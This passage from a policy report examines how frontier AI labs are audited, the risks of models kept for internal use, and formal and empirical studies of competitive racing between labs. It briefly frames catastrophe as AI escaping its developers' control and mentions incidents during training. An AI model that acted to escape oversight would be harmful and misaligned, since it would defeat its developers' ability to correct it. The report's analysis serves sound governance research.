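The access is substantial by past standards. ITPro reported that it can include unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. METR may set its own priorities within the agreed limits. By contrast, outside investigators had a total of six days on site after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

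But the assessors cannot talk to staff as freely as an employee can. If staff who are not on Apollo's approved list contact its assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

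Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, one of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate for access that Altman had publicly promised, and said nobody had a good answer.

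OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company has legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and the security of its models. A restriction on conversations with staff is harder to justify on those grounds, because assessors who have already seen unreleased models could sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees.

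Mowshowitz also noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They therefore could not have explained why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2. Transluce may be better able to explain such decisions after a second assessment, which it and OpenAI hope to conduct over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results affect release decisions.

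### Models that may stay inside the labs

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* added that another option was to offer limited access through business and scientific applications. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first. Exame (2026) noted that neither company had announced a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI had launched a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation the day before.

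Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but it does not protect anyone from what the model does inside the company, where employees may give it access to code, computing and confidential systems. The incidents behind OpenAI's pauses happened during training and testing, before any customer was involved. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI had written in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model.

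Unreleased models still have commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release an experimental system it called Model 2, but that its staff used it "heavily" for coding, work with agents and producing data. A lab that uses such a model to build its next product can gain much of the model's value without releasing it. This reduces the pressure to release the model, but it gives the lab a new reason to keep using it, and outsiders have less chance to notice its faults.

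Checks that begin only when a company plans a launch would miss these risks. METR tried another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a release was due. The companies still decided what confidential information METR could publish.

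## What formal models and interviews say about racing

None of the cases shows what a lab would have done without rivals. In a formal model, a researcher can add a rival to a race, or move one closer to the leader, and leave everything else unchanged. This helps identify the conditions that make competition dangerous, but it cannot show that those conditions hold at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Trading safety for speed

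*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that later papers still cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

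In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity could stand for how much of the market the loser misses out on.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team, the follower, by Δ. The follower can win only by making its safety more than Δ lower than the leader's. If it wins by a tiny margin, its expected payoff is *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the safest the leader can be without tempting the follower to overtake. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

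| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Follower wins if its safety is below | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower could win with a safety level of about 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2, also 0.1, so the follower has no reason to cut safety further. Halving the lead halves the leader's safety level, and raising enmity from 0.8 to 1 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4. The follower never wins in this model, but the possibility that it might is enough to make the leader take less care.

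In the model, knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, a result that surprised its inventors. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. With five teams, the last figure rises to 67%, because a close second becomes more likely. OpenAI's reported rush to launch before Anthropic in November 2022 fits this result.

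Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds nearly the opposite, that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. In its model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk disaster, and the risk grows with the gap. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning about a rival can only tempt them to take more risk. Firms that choose repeatedly can hold back on condition that the other does too, but they need to see whether it has. Models that labs use only internally would therefore make an agreement to slow down harder to keep.

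### A commercial prize and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster labs would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps its business and one also wins a commercial prize, which labs that finish early are more likely to win.

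Gan expresses the pressure to race as a hurdle, the smallest cut in total danger for which a lab will accept another month of delay. Under a rule shared by all labs, the hurdle is *r*, the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later. For a racing lab, it is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

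With three labs, an *r* of 0.25%, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The 7.5% comes from the prize, and the 0.75% is three times *r* because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
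|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing labs are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then assumed that labs spend half their computing on research and chose *κ* to produce that share when labs race. The other rows are results, and they depend heavily on the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the labs spend half their computing on research.

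Gan's second proposition is that each extra lab raises every lab's hurdle, but the direction of this effect depends partly on how Gan counts danger. The proposition assumes that the industry's total danger stays the same when a lab joins and all labs work at the same pace. If each new lab brings its own danger instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry into more firms raises risk, because the firms move resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, the firms in its model race to build AGI even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

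Gan also tests what happens when one lab slows down alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this reduction is only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. But a fall of 18 points is large, and it weakens Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause.

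### Publishing everything

Gan's most surprising proposition is that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately, even though publication usually seems likely to speed up a race by helping those behind. In the model, every finding advances all the labs together, so no lab can use research to get ahead and the prize gives no lab a reason to hurry. Each lab's research also adds to a single shared danger, and the lab has to take that danger fully into account.

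Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this because labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. In the model, catastrophe means AI escaping its developers' control, so the model doesn't account for criminals who might use published research to build dangerous systems.

Armstrong's model predicts the opposite for equal labs. If two teams have the same capability, Δ is zero and so is the winner's safety. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still win by cutting precautions, whereas Gan's labs cannot get ahead once they share their findings. Labs that published all their research could still compete on how quickly they tested and launched products, so Armstrong's assumption seems closer to the release decisions at OpenAI and Google.

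Gan fixes safety research at 5% of each lab's computing power, so a lab in the model can't save time by skipping a test. Raising the share to 25% for every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, because the labs respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

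The model also leaves out what customers pay during the takeoff, which is a serious omission for a study of commercial pressure. Including these payments could change the results in either direction. A lab that did almost no research would have far more computing power to sell, but its customers might leave for a lab with a better AI model.

### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of a lab whose new AI can both find and exploit software flaws. The lab can release the AI to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers can use it.

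The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Because the attacker's route is shorter, giving both sides a better AI model hardly helps the defender. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's losses barely change. If the defender has Mythos and the attacker has only the previous model, those losses fall by more than a quarter.

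Giving defenders early access was the lab's best choice in 80–95% of random draws, depending on which model replaced which. For Mythos, the best head start was 24 weeks when there were two flaws to fix. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. The draws varied estimates of how often each model succeeds at steps such as writing a patch. GPT-5.1 produced those estimates by reading benchmark results and giving its judgement as each of five imaginary security experts. The draws therefore test whether the answer holds when one language model's estimates differ across five roles.

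Landolt and colleagues also chose the cost of delay themselves, because no public data on it exist. Early access remained the best choice across the range of costs they examined. But their model counts the defender's welfare in full as part of the lab's payoff, and it includes no rival lab that might sell a similar AI system in the meantime. They therefore show that early access can be best for a lab that cares about defenders and is willing to wait, but not that it would be best for a lab concerned mainly with revenue.

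### What researchers expect labs to do

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, out of 182 invited. They found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Field alone identified the recurring themes.

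One question was whether labs would publicly release AI that could speed up AI research. The most common reason for expecting a release was financial pressure, which came up in ten transcripts. Participants said that labs depend on investors and revenue. One start-up founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive." Some added that no lab could afford to hold back while competitors launched.

But in twelve transcripts, participants gave competition as a reason to keep such a model private, because releasing it would help rivals do research faster. In ten, they mentioned scarce computing, which a lab might rather use for its own research than for serving customers. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected labs to keep these models internal and a fifth expected public release. Competition may therefore lead a lab to develop a model faster but release it later. The race models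 leave out this possibility because their only reward is for finishing first.

The participants were making forecasts about future models, not describing launches they had worked on. The sample was small and chosen partly through personal contacts, so the counts are better evidence of which arguments circulate among researchers than of how common each view is. A conflict between commercial incentives and safety came up as a concern in only three transcripts.

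### An experiment with a simple race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the payments from individual rounds.

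Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk was highest for a player who always chose Unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction.

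The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy a rival's carelessness. When two players were level, one who had just played Safe had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who had just played Safe were less likely to switch to Unsafe when they were ahead, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern did not hold for players who had just played Unsafe.

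The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe play also earned more in every round, so people had a reason to choose it apart from the race. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster at an AI lab could hurt millions of other people.

Fernández Domingos and Han say that direct evidence on races of this kind is limited. A statistical study of real releases would need to compare many models, recording how long each lab tested its model and how close its nearest rival was at the time.

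### When competition lowers safety and when it raises it

In Armstrong's and Gan's models, safety slows a developer down or uses computing it could put into the race, and it never attracts customers, so competition can hardly raise safety. Competition can raise it if customers leave an unreliable product for a rival's, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this. But the dangers in Gan's model fall mostly on other people, so customers have much less reason to switch because of them.

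Labs' incentive to race also depends on whether they compete for one final prize or earn money along the way. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster, the pace of safety progress and the firms' continuing income are all low, and that restraint is the only equilibrium when all three are high. A firm with a good income presumably has more to lose from a disaster that would end that income. So a profitable lab that believes such a disaster is likely enough to threaten its income might be more cautious than one that is losing money and hoping to dominate the market later.

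Outsiders can rarely observe how much effort a lab puts into safety. Customers can't reward care they can't see, and a lab that wrongly assumes its rival is neglecting safety may cut its own precautions. This is also why nobody has measured Armstrong's *s* or *e* for a real company. The models usually include only two or three labs, often identical, so they leave out the differences between Google and a start-up that needs new investors every year.

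Finally, each of these formal models treats a company as a single decision-maker with one goal. A real lab has executives, safety staff, investors and often a partner with its own launch date, all with different information and goals. A lab can therefore release an AI model too early even when waiting would be better for the company as a whole. For example, the manager who sets the date may never hear what the testers found, a problem that reducing competition would not fix.
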